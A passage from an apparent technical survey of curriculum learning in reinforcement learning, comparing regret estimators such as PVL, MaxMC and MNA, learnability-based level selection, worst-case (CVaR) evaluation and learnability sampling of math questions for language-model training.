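| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.499 |

Increasing the number of attempts makes this estimate worse, although more attempts usually help. With five attempts, the adversary chooses the coin toss over a level where the student succeeds 60% of the time and could learn to succeed every time, because that level's regret is only 0.4.

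MaxMC is wrong in the same way. Once the coin lands heads, R_max stays at 1 for the rest of training, so the estimate stays at 0.5 even if the student correctly predicts 0.5. PVL averages 0.25 because the student beats its prediction by 0.5 half the time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* warns that errors in PVL and MaxMC can lead a generator to overemphasise tasks where the student does badly because of randomness.

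Taking the maximum is safer if the level is deterministic and only the agent's actions are random. The best attempt then cannot exceed the best possible return, because repeating its actions would earn the same return again. In the T-mazes, for example, an antagonist that turns at random will probably find the goal at least once in five attempts. Its best return averages 0.94 and the student's return averages 0, so the estimated regret is close to the true regret of 1. PAIRED's estimate in the T-mazes is 0 only if it compares the two agents' average returns. Using the antagonist's best attempt is more accurate there, but it also rewards the adversary for continuing to choose levels with irreducible regret.

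The highest recorded return can also go out of date. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) store this return for each vehicle in each traffic scenario, and a single policy controls all the vehicles. A car may have achieved its highest return when other cars gave way more readily. That return may become impossible as the shared policy changes, but MaxMC still uses it to estimate the car's regret.

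### Testing the scores in a robot simulator

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked what PVL and MaxMC measure in practice using JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot must drive to a goal without hitting walls. The robot knows the goal's direction, but its laser sensor reaches only 6 metres on a map 11 metres across.

The researchers ran the best student from level replay with MaxMC on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins by success rate. They then ran the student on those levels again and calculated each score.

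| Score | Correlation with success rate | Link with learnability |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMC | 0.61 | None |
| PVL | 0.51 | Weak, with high variance |

The positive correlations with success rate are the clearest sign of a problem with the estimates. On solvable levels where every success gives about the same return, regret falls as the success rate rises, so an accurate estimate would have a strongly negative correlation.

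The scores' weak correlations with learnability are less useful for judging whether the scores track regret. Learnability is the success rate multiplied by the failure rate, so it peaks at a success rate of 50%. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, even exact regret on solvable levels has no linear correlation with learnability.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates cause the problem, because a robot that sees only part of the map cannot predict its return accurately. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose five solvable levels look the same to the student until the end of the episode, when it earns 1 for success or 0 for failure. It has solved all but the first at least once. If V cannot tell the levels apart, it predicts the average, 0.5, for all of them. The table sets γ and λ to 1:

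| Success rate | True regret | PVL, accurate V | PVL, V = 0.5 | MaxMC, accurate V | MaxMC, V = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the value predictions are accurate, MaxMC equals the true regret on every level the student has solved, and PVL equals learnability. If all the levels share one prediction instead, PVL is highest on the level the student has already mastered, and MaxMC is the same on that level as on one the student solves 10% of the time.

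The levels that the algorithms stored for training fit this pattern. In the buffer of level replay with MaxMC, the student's success rate had a mean of 84% and a median of 98%. For ACCEL with MaxMC, the mean was 97% and the median 100%. Much of the training therefore went to levels the student could already solve. The student did better when level replay and ACCEL used learnability as the score instead of MaxMC, which suggests that the MaxMC scores were limiting both methods.

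The correlations come from a single trained student in one simulator, so they may differ elsewhere. The explanation based on value estimates is a hypothesis that the researchers did not test directly.

### An oracle score that needs to know which levels are solvable

To find out whether the problem was regret itself or the estimates of it, Rutherford and colleagues tested an oracle score, 1 − p, where p is the student's measured success rate. On a solvable level where success always earns a reward of 1, this score is the student's exact regret. They sampled only solvable levels and trained the student on those with the highest scores. This was the only regret-based method to match learnability sampling on both the hardest random levels and the hand-designed test levels.

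The same score did poorly when the program could also sample unsolvable levels. The student never succeeds on these, so each one scores 1, the highest possible value. Suppose 10% of 5,000 sampled levels are unsolvable and the buffer holds 100 levels. All 500 unsolvable levels would have the top score and could fill the buffer.

This result is consistent with the argument that a regret-maximising adversary avoids unsolvable tasks, because true regret on an unsolvable level is 0 if all failures give the same return. The score 1 − p assumes a best return of 1 on every level, so it doesn't measure regret on unsolvable ones. The result shows that the protection against unsolvable tasks comes from knowing the best possible return, which is the part of regret that developers usually can't calculate.

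The difficulty is greatest on levels that the student has never solved:

| Level | True regret | 1 − p | MaxMC with accurate V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solvable but never solved | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither score separates the first two levels. Scoring levels by 1 − p fills training with impossible levels, while MaxMC filters out both kinds, as it does in ATLAS. A developer needs another tool to tell the two apart, such as a solver, a stronger agent or a generator that produces only solvable levels.

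Even MaxMC may not exclude every impossible level in JaxNav, because failed attempts can have different returns. A collision subtracts 4 points and each time step subtracts 0.01. If one failed attempt has a higher return than the student usually predicts, an impossible level can have a positive score. In the experiments, the levels selected by learnability were considerably more likely to be solvable than those in level replay's buffer.

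### Maximised Negative Advantage

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes a score based on moments when an episode was going well and then went wrong. PVL misses these moments because it counts only results that are better than predicted. MaxMC requires at least one high return on the level, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

The new score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), looks n steps ahead from step t. At each point j steps ahead, it adds the rewards collected since step t to the predicted return from there:

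Q_j = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{j−1}r_{t+j−1} + γ^j V(s_{t+j})

Here s_{t+j} is the state at that point. The regret estimate is the highest of these totals minus the last one:

G_t^(n) = max(Q₀, Q₁, …, Q_n) − Q_n

MNA takes a weighted average of these estimates over different values of n, then averages the result over the episode. If the student has never solved a level, that level's MNA is set to 0.

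Suppose V predicts a return of 0.5 at the start of a maze, 0.8 once the student enters the right corridor and 0.3 after it turns back, and the student then fails and earns 0. Over the whole episode, the estimate is the highest prediction minus the actual return, or 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. PVL with γ = λ = 1 is 0, because the actual return is below every prediction.

If the environment is deterministic and V is accurate, the student could have repeated its first moves and then earned 0.8 on average from the corridor, so the best possible return is at least 0.8. This reasoning fails when the environment involves chance. In the coin-toss level, looking ahead to the outcome gives a regret estimate of 0.5 after tails and 0 after heads, averaging 0.25, although the true regret is 0.

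An inaccurate V can also make an impossible level look promising, so MNA assigns a score of 0 to levels the student has never solved. Like MaxMC, it therefore misses regret on solvable levels that the student cannot yet solve.

MNA was combined with DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), which builds the maze while the student explores it. Whenever the student sees new squares, the generator fills them with walls, empty space, the goal, a key or a door. It receives rewards based on the student's next steps instead of a single reward for the whole maze, so it can more easily learn which choices made the maze difficult.

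They tested three environments with eight training runs per method. In the key mazes, every test level required the student to unlock a door, but few randomly generated mazes did. In Sokoban, the student had to push boxes to storage locations. The table gives average success rates on hand-designed test levels:

| Method | Score | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | 76% | 52% | 0% |
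| Level replay | PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Level replay | MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Level replay | MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL | PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL | MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen | MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

MNA made the largest difference in the key mazes, where random sampling rarely produces difficult levels. In Sokoban, it made no difference to level replay, and with ACCEL it did much worse than MaxMC. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the solvable ones are hard. The researchers suggest that MaxMC may work better when many of the levels the student can sometimes solve are hard.

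PVL and MaxMC worked less well as rewards for a generator. DEGen with either score did no better than domain randomisation and usually did worse. A generator trained to maximise a score can learn to produce the levels where that score is most wrong, while level replay can choose only from randomly generated levels.

DEGen's advantage also depends on maze size. When students trained in 17-by-17 key mazes, DEGen reached 78% and level replay with MNA reached 77%. In 21-by-21 mazes, DEGen reached 80% and level replay reached 43%. DEGen took nearly four times as long as level replay for the same number of student updates, so these comparisons do not show which method is better for a fixed amount of computing.

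DEGen builds the maze during play, which also changes the game on which the guarantee is based. In the T-mazes, choosing a corridor at random protects the student because the adversary must place the goal first. DEGen removes this protection because it can place the goal after observing which corridor the student enters.

The experiments show that MNA can produce better students, but they do not measure how closely it matches true regret. The ordinary mazes would allow that comparison, since a program can calculate the best possible return in each one.

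### Adding prediction errors or measuring parameter changes

*TRACED* keeps PVL and adds a second term:

estimated regret = PVL + α × average transition-prediction loss

A separate network predicts what will happen after each action. The transition-prediction loss measures its errors, and the positive number α sets how much they count in the regret estimate. The researchers reason that regret depends partly on future states, so errors in predicting those states should help to estimate it. They also prove an upper bound on one component of regret in terms of this loss, but this bound does not limit the error of the whole estimate.

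A level can be hard to predict even when the student has no room to improve on it. No network can predict a fair coin toss, so the extra term would remain high on the coin-toss level even though the student has no regret.

*TRACED* also prioritizes levels that seem to help the student on other levels. It estimates this benefit from how much the regret estimates of replayed levels fall after the student trains on a given level. On 12 test mazes, the full method's average success rate after 10,000 updates was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and training took about 6% longer. Because the method combines both changes, this result alone does not isolate the contribution of the new regret estimate. In separate tests, the prediction term made the complexity of the training levels grow faster, and the transfer measure added a further improvement.

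Instead of estimating regret, *PACE* (2026) makes a trial update to the student on a level, scores the level by how much the student's parameters change, and then discards the update. This score does not require knowing the best possible return. But a large change is not necessarily an improvement, since a lucky guess on a coin-toss level can also change the parameters.

### How estimation error weakens the guarantee

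A weaker guarantee still holds if the estimation error is bounded on every level. Suppose the estimate for the final student is at most a above the true regret and at most b below it. At equilibrium, the adversary chooses only levels with the highest estimates, and no other policy earns a higher average return on those levels than the student does. Let W be the student's largest true regret.

1. On the level where the true regret is W, the estimate is at least W − b.
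2. The adversary's levels have estimates at least as high, so the true regret on each of them is at least W − a − b.
3. A minimax-regret policy would average at most r* on the adversary's levels. The student does at least as well, so its average regret there is also at most r*.

Therefore

W ≤ r* + a + b

If regret estimates are off by at most ε in either direction, the student's worst-case regret is at most r* + 2ε, where r* is the minimum achievable. With an error of up to 0.05, for example, it is at most 0.1 above the minimum. Overestimating regret by the same amount on every level does no harm, because the adversary's choices stay the same.

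The success theorem can also still hold. Under its conditions, a deterministic student that fails on a solvable level has regret of at least C, the gap between success and failure. If r* + a + b is less than C, the student, if deterministic, still succeeds on every solvable level.

For the estimators developers use, however, a and b can be too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose the level space contains only the coin-toss level and mazes that a single policy can solve, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. That policy has no regret on any level, so r* = 0. A student that stands still in every maze has a true regret of 1 there, but with accurate predictions its MaxMC score is 0. The coin-toss level has a MaxMC score of 0.5, so the adversary chooses only that level. The student can't improve its return there and the adversary can't find a higher score, so this is an equilibrium.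 The student's worst-case regret is 1, even though it could have been 0.

High average accuracy would not prevent this, because the adversary looks for the levels with the highest estimated regret. An estimator could be exact on 99.9% of levels and still fail if the adversary finds the few whose regret is greatly overestimated.

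## How unevenly trained agents cover hard levels, and selection by learnability

A developer who cannot trust the regret estimates in training can still test the finished student. Researchers often report its average success rate on a small set of hand-designed levels. One failure on a solvable level disproves the claim that the student can solve every solvable level, but a high average cannot confirm it. If a student fails on 1% of solvable levels, a random sample of ten has about a 90% chance of including none of those failures. Hand-designed levels are not a random sample, so success on them doesn't show how often the student fails elsewhere.

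Random test levels have the opposite weakness, because most of them may be easy. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) compared PATH, a method that makes mazes harder step by step along many separate paths, with three existing methods. On 1,000 random mazes, students trained by PATH solved 99.4%, compared with 95.0% for domain randomisation, 97.7% for level replay (PLR) and 97.6% for ACCEL. On ten hard mazes designed by hand, PATH's students solved about 98%, while those trained by PLR and ACCEL solved around 80%.

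The choice of average also matters. On the ten hard mazes, ACCEL's ordinary mean was about 80%, but its interquartile mean was nearly perfect. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so it excluded most of ACCEL's failures.

### Measuring success on the worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues propose measuring each student on the levels where it does worst. They use the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of success, which is the average success rate on the worst α per cent of sampled levels:

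1. A program samples 10,000 random levels in which the goal is reachable.
2. The student plays each level for 10 episodes.
3. The program selects the α per cent of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. The student plays the selected levels again. Its average success rate in these new episodes is the CVaR.

At α = 100%, the CVaR is the ordinary average. Lower values of α can separate students with the same average. Suppose one student always solves 99% of levels and never solves the rest, while another has a 99% chance of solving each level:

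| Worst levels included | Student that never solves 1% of levels | Student with a 99% chance on every level |
|---|---|---|
| α = 100% | 99% | 99% |
| α = 10% | 90% | 99% |
| α = 1% | 0% | 99% |

The second round of episodes matters because some levels score badly in the first round only by chance. The second student would fail at least once in 10 episodes on nearly a tenth of the levels. If the program scored the worst 1% of levels on the same episodes it used to select them, the CVaR would be about 86% instead of 99%.

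The error grows when there are fewer episodes. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, simulated 2,000 levels that each had a true success rate of 50%, with four episodes per level. When they selected and scored the worst quarter of levels on the same episodes, the measured success rate was 19%. It rose to 49% when they selected the worst quarter on one set of episodes and scored it on another, then swapped the sets and averaged the results.

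With new episodes, the error is smaller and in the other direction. The estimate tends to be slightly too high because the selected levels include some where the agent was merely unlucky and leave out some where it truly does worse.

CVaR can disprove a minimax-regret claim but not confirm one. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every level has a policy that always solves it, the student's average regret on the selected levels is 1 minus the CVaR, so its worst-case regret is at least that large. But at α = 1%, the CVaR averages over the worst 100 of 10,000 sampled levels, so one level that the student never solves lowers it by at most one percentage point. A type of level that the generator produces once in 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample.

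### How Sampling For Learnability chooses levels

Rutherford and colleagues used this test to evaluate Sampling For Learnability (SFL), which trains students on levels they solve sometimes but not always. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The program samples N random levels and runs the current student on each for L time steps.
2. It measures the student's success rate p on each level and calculates the level's learnability, p(1 − p).
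3. It stores the K levels with the highest learnability.
4. The student trains for T updates. In each update, a share ρ of its levels comes from the store and the rest are new random levels.
5. The program replaces the store with a new one, starting again at step 1.

Learnability is 0 when the student always succeeds or always fails, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and peaks at 0.25 at a success rate of 50%. Rutherford and colleagues interpret it as expected improvement, because the success rate p is the student's chance of a successful attempt it can learn from, and 1 − p is how much its success rate could still rise.

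A student with a single adjustable weight x illustrates why the product p(1 − p) is a sensible measure. If its success rate is p = 1/(1 + e^−x), the slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so raising x by a small amount h raises the success rate by about h × p(1 − p). With h = 0.1, a student that succeeds half the time gains about 2.5 percentage points, while one that succeeds 1% of the time gains about 0.1. Tzannetos and colleagues (2023) had proved that, in two simple learning settings, choosing the task with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step. A neural network has many weights and can forget one level while learning another, so the result does not carry over exactly.

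Levels with high learnability can be rare. In JaxNav, the robot-navigation simulator, the levels SFL sampled during training had an average learnability of 0.01, and the student's median success rate on them was 99%. The levels SFL selected had an average learnability of 0.22 and an average success rate of 59%. The PLR and ACCEL buffers held mostly mastered levels, and their average learnability was 0.01 to 0.02.

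Finding these levels takes a lot of simulation. In JaxNav, SFL ran 5,000 levels for 2,000 steps each before each set of 50 updates, which comes to 10 million steps for scoring, compared with about 6.6 million for training. Scoring still took much less time than the updates because the simulator can run thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor. With a simulated customer whose every reply comes from a language model, the same amount of scoring could take longer than training.

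### Results in four environments

Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL:

| Environment | Training runs per method | Average or hand-designed tests | Worst random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | 10 | All methods had similar averages on random levels | SFL did best over a wide range of α |
| JaxNav, four robots | 5 | SFL did best on hand-designed and random maps | Not part of the main comparison |
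| Minigrid mazes | 10 | Most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes | SFL did significantly better |
| XLand-Minigrid | 5 | SFL had a higher mean return than PLR and domain randomisation | SFL did better than both |

In the single-robot experiments, all the methods solved the vast majority of random levels, so their averages were similar, but SFL's students did better on the levels they found hardest. In XLand-Minigrid, the tasks come from a fixed database, so ACCEL could not edit them and was left out of the comparison.

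In most environments, SFL's advantage does not come from extra computing time. SFL made fewer updates in single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid to make up for its scoring runs, and scoring took only about 6% of each iteration in Minigrid. With four robots, however, every method made the same number of updates, and one training run on the same type of graphics card took about 25 hours with SFL and 18 with ACCEL.

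The advantage also depended on how hard the test levels were. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls in Minigrid from 60 to 30, all the methods had very similar CVaRs. In JaxNav, SFL still led after the same reduction, since even a few obstacles can make steering difficult.

Whether levels are solvable can matter as much as which score is used to select them. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues made most of their pairs of grids and instructions solvable, domain randomisation caught up with PLR⊥ and ACCEL both on average and in CVaR.

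Rutherford and colleagues then tested whether SFL works only because it leaves out levels with a success rate of 0 or 100%. A version that gave the same score to every level in between did worse than SFL but beat all the earlier curriculum methods in single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. A second version preferred levels that the student solved rarely but at least once, much like the score in *Frontier Learning*. It matched SFL in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. A third preferred levels that the student almost always solved. It was clearly worse in JaxNav but came closest to SFL in XLand-Minigrid. Leaving out the two extremes therefore accounts for part of the benefit, and the best weighting of the remaining levels varies between environments.

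### Levels that learnability scores badly

Regret and learnability can rank the same levels very differently. In this table, success pays 1 and failure pays 0, including in the T-maze:

| Level | Success rate | Regret | Learnability | Can training reduce the regret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 100% | 0 | 0 | There is none |
| Solved half the time | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Solvable but never solved | 0% | 1 | 0 | Yes, if the student can find a solution |
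| Unsolvable | 0% | 0 | 0 | There is none |
| T-maze, guessed at random | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | Only by raising it in the other T-maze |

Learnability rules out unsolvable levels by scoring them 0, without any estimate of the best possible return, but it also scores 0 on solvable levels where the student always fails. The student that always solves 99% of levels and never solves the other 1% has a learnability of 0 on every level, so SFL does not favor the levels the student fails. The student's worst-case regret is still 1, the highest possible in this example.

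This problem may be temporary if practice on other levels eventually leads to a first success on the hard ones. Their learnability then rises above 0, and SFL can select them. But if the hard levels require an unrelated skill, the agent may never succeed on them.

The T-maze has the highest possible learnability although the student has nothing more to learn there. If half of 5,000 sampled levels are T-mazes and the student guesses in each, 2,500 levels have a true learnability of 0.25, and they could fill a store of 1,000 levels. Even then, about a quarter of SFL's training levels would be ordinary mazes if half of each batch were new random levels, as in the Minigrid experiments. In JaxNav, all the training levels came from the store, so a store full of T-mazes would leave no ordinary mazes to train on.

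SFL may escape this stall. Suppose the store contains equal numbers of both T-mazes. Turning left or right then earns the same on average, so random fluctuations in training can push the student towards always turning left. It would then always succeed in one T-maze and always fail in the other, so both would have a learnability of 0 and SFL would stop choosing them. Training could continue on ordinary mazes, but the student's largest regret in the T-mazes would have risen from 0.5 to 1. A regret-maximising adversary would not allow this escape, because it would respond by putting the goal on the right.

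SFL therefore has no minimax-regret guarantee. The CVaR results are evidence that it performs better on the worst sampled levels in particular environments, but they do not bound its regret on other levels.

Rutherford and colleagues limit the score to deterministic levels that end in either success or failure. For other environments, they suggest using the variance of the return over repeated attempts. The score would then depend on reward scale again, because multiplying all the rewards on a level by 10 multiplies the variance of the return by 100. A score that uses only success rates avoids this, but it treats an important success and a trivial one alike.

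### Choosing questions for language models

Learnability suits the training of language models on mathematics because a program can mark each final answer as right or wrong. Each question acts as a level. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, tested the score on this kind of training. Before each update, their program usually does the following:

1. It samples four times as many questions as the update needs.
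2. The model answers each question eight times.
3. The program calculates p(1 − p) from the share of correct answers.
4. The model trains on the quarter of the questions with the highest scores.

The researchers added LILO to three training algorithms and used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K grade-school problems, and ORZ57K a mix of 57,000 questions. The last column compares how many training steps each version needed to reach the best test accuracy achieved without LILO.

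| Algorithm | Training questions | Test accuracy without LILO | Test accuracy with LILO | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times fewer |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times fewer |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times fewer |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times fewer |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times fewer |

LILO saves less time when answering the extra questions takes up a large share of each step. A PPO step took about 280 seconds with LILO and 220 without it, so the 2.5-fold reduction in steps on MATH roughly halved the training time. VinePPO already generates many answers for each question, so LILO lengthened its steps by only 2.5%.

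The gains in accuracy were consistent but modest. On GSM8K, accuracy on the training questions approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO did not change the ratio between the two. Questions with high learnability also became harder to find as the model mastered more of them, so the VinePPO run on GSM8K sampled eight times as many questions as it needed. In another test, LILO still found many questions with high learnability for a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, but training on them barely improved the model.

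Foster and colleagues give a theoretical reason to avoid questions with low learnability. Several common algorithms compare the reward for each answer with the model's average reward on the question. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is 0 and the question does not change the model. For questions in between, they show that, under certain assumptions, one small training step satisfies approximately

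improvement ≤ β × G × p(1 − p)

Here β is the learning rate, and G measures how strongly the model's weights affect the probability of its answers. The bound implies that a question with low learnability cannot help much unless G is large, but not that one with high learnability will help. The theorem therefore does not prove the paper's conclusion that prioritising learnability maximises expected improvement.

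*MMR1* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, gives a bound in the other direction, in which expected improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the reward. The proof assumes that the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant times that variance. Such an assumption can fail, as in Foster and colleagues' example of a question that cannot be learned. If the model must guess the result of a fair coin toss, its rewards vary as much as possible, but neither answer is better on average, so the expected gradient is 0.

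The standard form of GRPO subtracts the mean reward for a question from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. This division cancels the factor p(1 − p) in the bound, provided the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the question. With this algorithm, the theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a success rate of 50% to one of 10%.

Other developers use the pass rate p, the share of correct answers, differently. According to Foster and colleagues, the DAPO training method only removes questions that the model always or never answers correctly, while the developers of Kimi k1.5 sampled questions in proportion to 1 − p. *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that the pass rate at a single training step does not capture a problem's true difficulty, and proposes choosing problems whose difficulty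 matches the model's current competence.

A few attempts give an unreliable estimate of a model's success rate on a hard question. A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts. LILO would then give that question the same score as an impossible one.

*QuestA* (2025) adds part of the solution to the prompts of hard questions. This makes the model more likely to answer correctly, so questions it always failed can start to affect training. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training with these hints can reach a success rate of at least 99% on the training questions, and it reports that the models also improved on hard questions outside the training set. The method needs a partial solution for every question it makes easier, and it cannot help with the coin toss unless the hint reveals the result.

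### Using learnability in a survival game and on legged robots

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* makes hard tasks reachable by creating easier ones that lead up to them. A language model writes new levels for the survival game Craftax as code, starting from an existing level. The method considers a starting level only if the student solves it at least half the time and solves each level already derived from it less than 25% of the time. Among the starting levels that qualify, it favours those with high learnability. The language model can then write levels that are harder than one the student can handle but easier than one it cannot.

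With this method, a low success rate did not always mean a level was hard. Craftax rewards many easy actions, such as eating or collecting resources, and students preferred these to the goal that the language model had set. The success rate could not distinguish a goal that was too hard from one the student neglected for other rewards, so the researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the student's recent average return in the full game. The complete method achieved a mean return 17% higher than the strongest competing method and had some success in late-game fights that the other methods never won, but these results reflect all its parts together and do not isolate the effect of learnability.

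Gilewicz and colleagues made a more direct comparison with five simulated four-legged robots. They ran PLR⊥ and a version of ACCEL whose edits also make terrain harder, each with learnability and with positive value loss (PVL), the regret estimate that averages better-than-predicted results. Their learnability version of PLR⊥ differed from the original SFL algorithm because it kept a long-term buffer. The table shows the average success rate on the worst quarter of random terrains at a quarter of full difficulty, over five training runs. The last column is for domain randomisation at a tenth of full difficulty.

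| Robot | PLR⊥, PVL | PLR⊥, learnability | ACCEL, PVL | ACCEL, learnability | Easy random terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 87.0% | 86.4% | 91.2% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| Go1 | 41.1% | 39.9% | 45.4% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Go2 | 18.3% | 17.1% | 19.0% | 15.0% | 27.1% |
| Barkour | 21.7% | 19.4% | 41.1% | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Spot | 10.6% | 11.9% | 11.8% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

Neither score was consistently better on the worst terrains. Results also varied between training runs, with standard deviations of up to about 8 percentage points. On seven types of terrain that no method had used in training, PLR⊥ had a higher average with learnability than with PVL for all five robots. The difference was largest for Barkour (45.2% versus 37.0%).

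PVL may have done better here than in JaxNav because the value network, unlike the robot, received a scan of the terrain and could therefore tell hard terrain from easy terrain. This fits the suggestion that poor value predictions caused the trouble in JaxNav, but Gilewicz and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The low success rates reflect the design of the test as well as the robots' skill on terrain. The test gave the robots random commands, including turns, and counted a run as a success only if the robot ended far enough from its start. Even a robot that followed every command perfectly would get far enough on only 62% of Spot's levels and 70% of Go1's and Go2's. Unlike Rutherford and colleagues, Gilewicz and colleagues also did not restrict these tests to solvable levels.

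Training on easy random terrain, which requires no buffer or score, beat all four replay variants on Go1 and Go2. Both versions of PLR⊥ sampled terrain at full difficulty, where students trained by any method solved at most about 19% of levels on Go1 and 5% on Go2. On these robots, changing the terrain generator improved performance on the worst levels more than changing the PLR⊥ score did.
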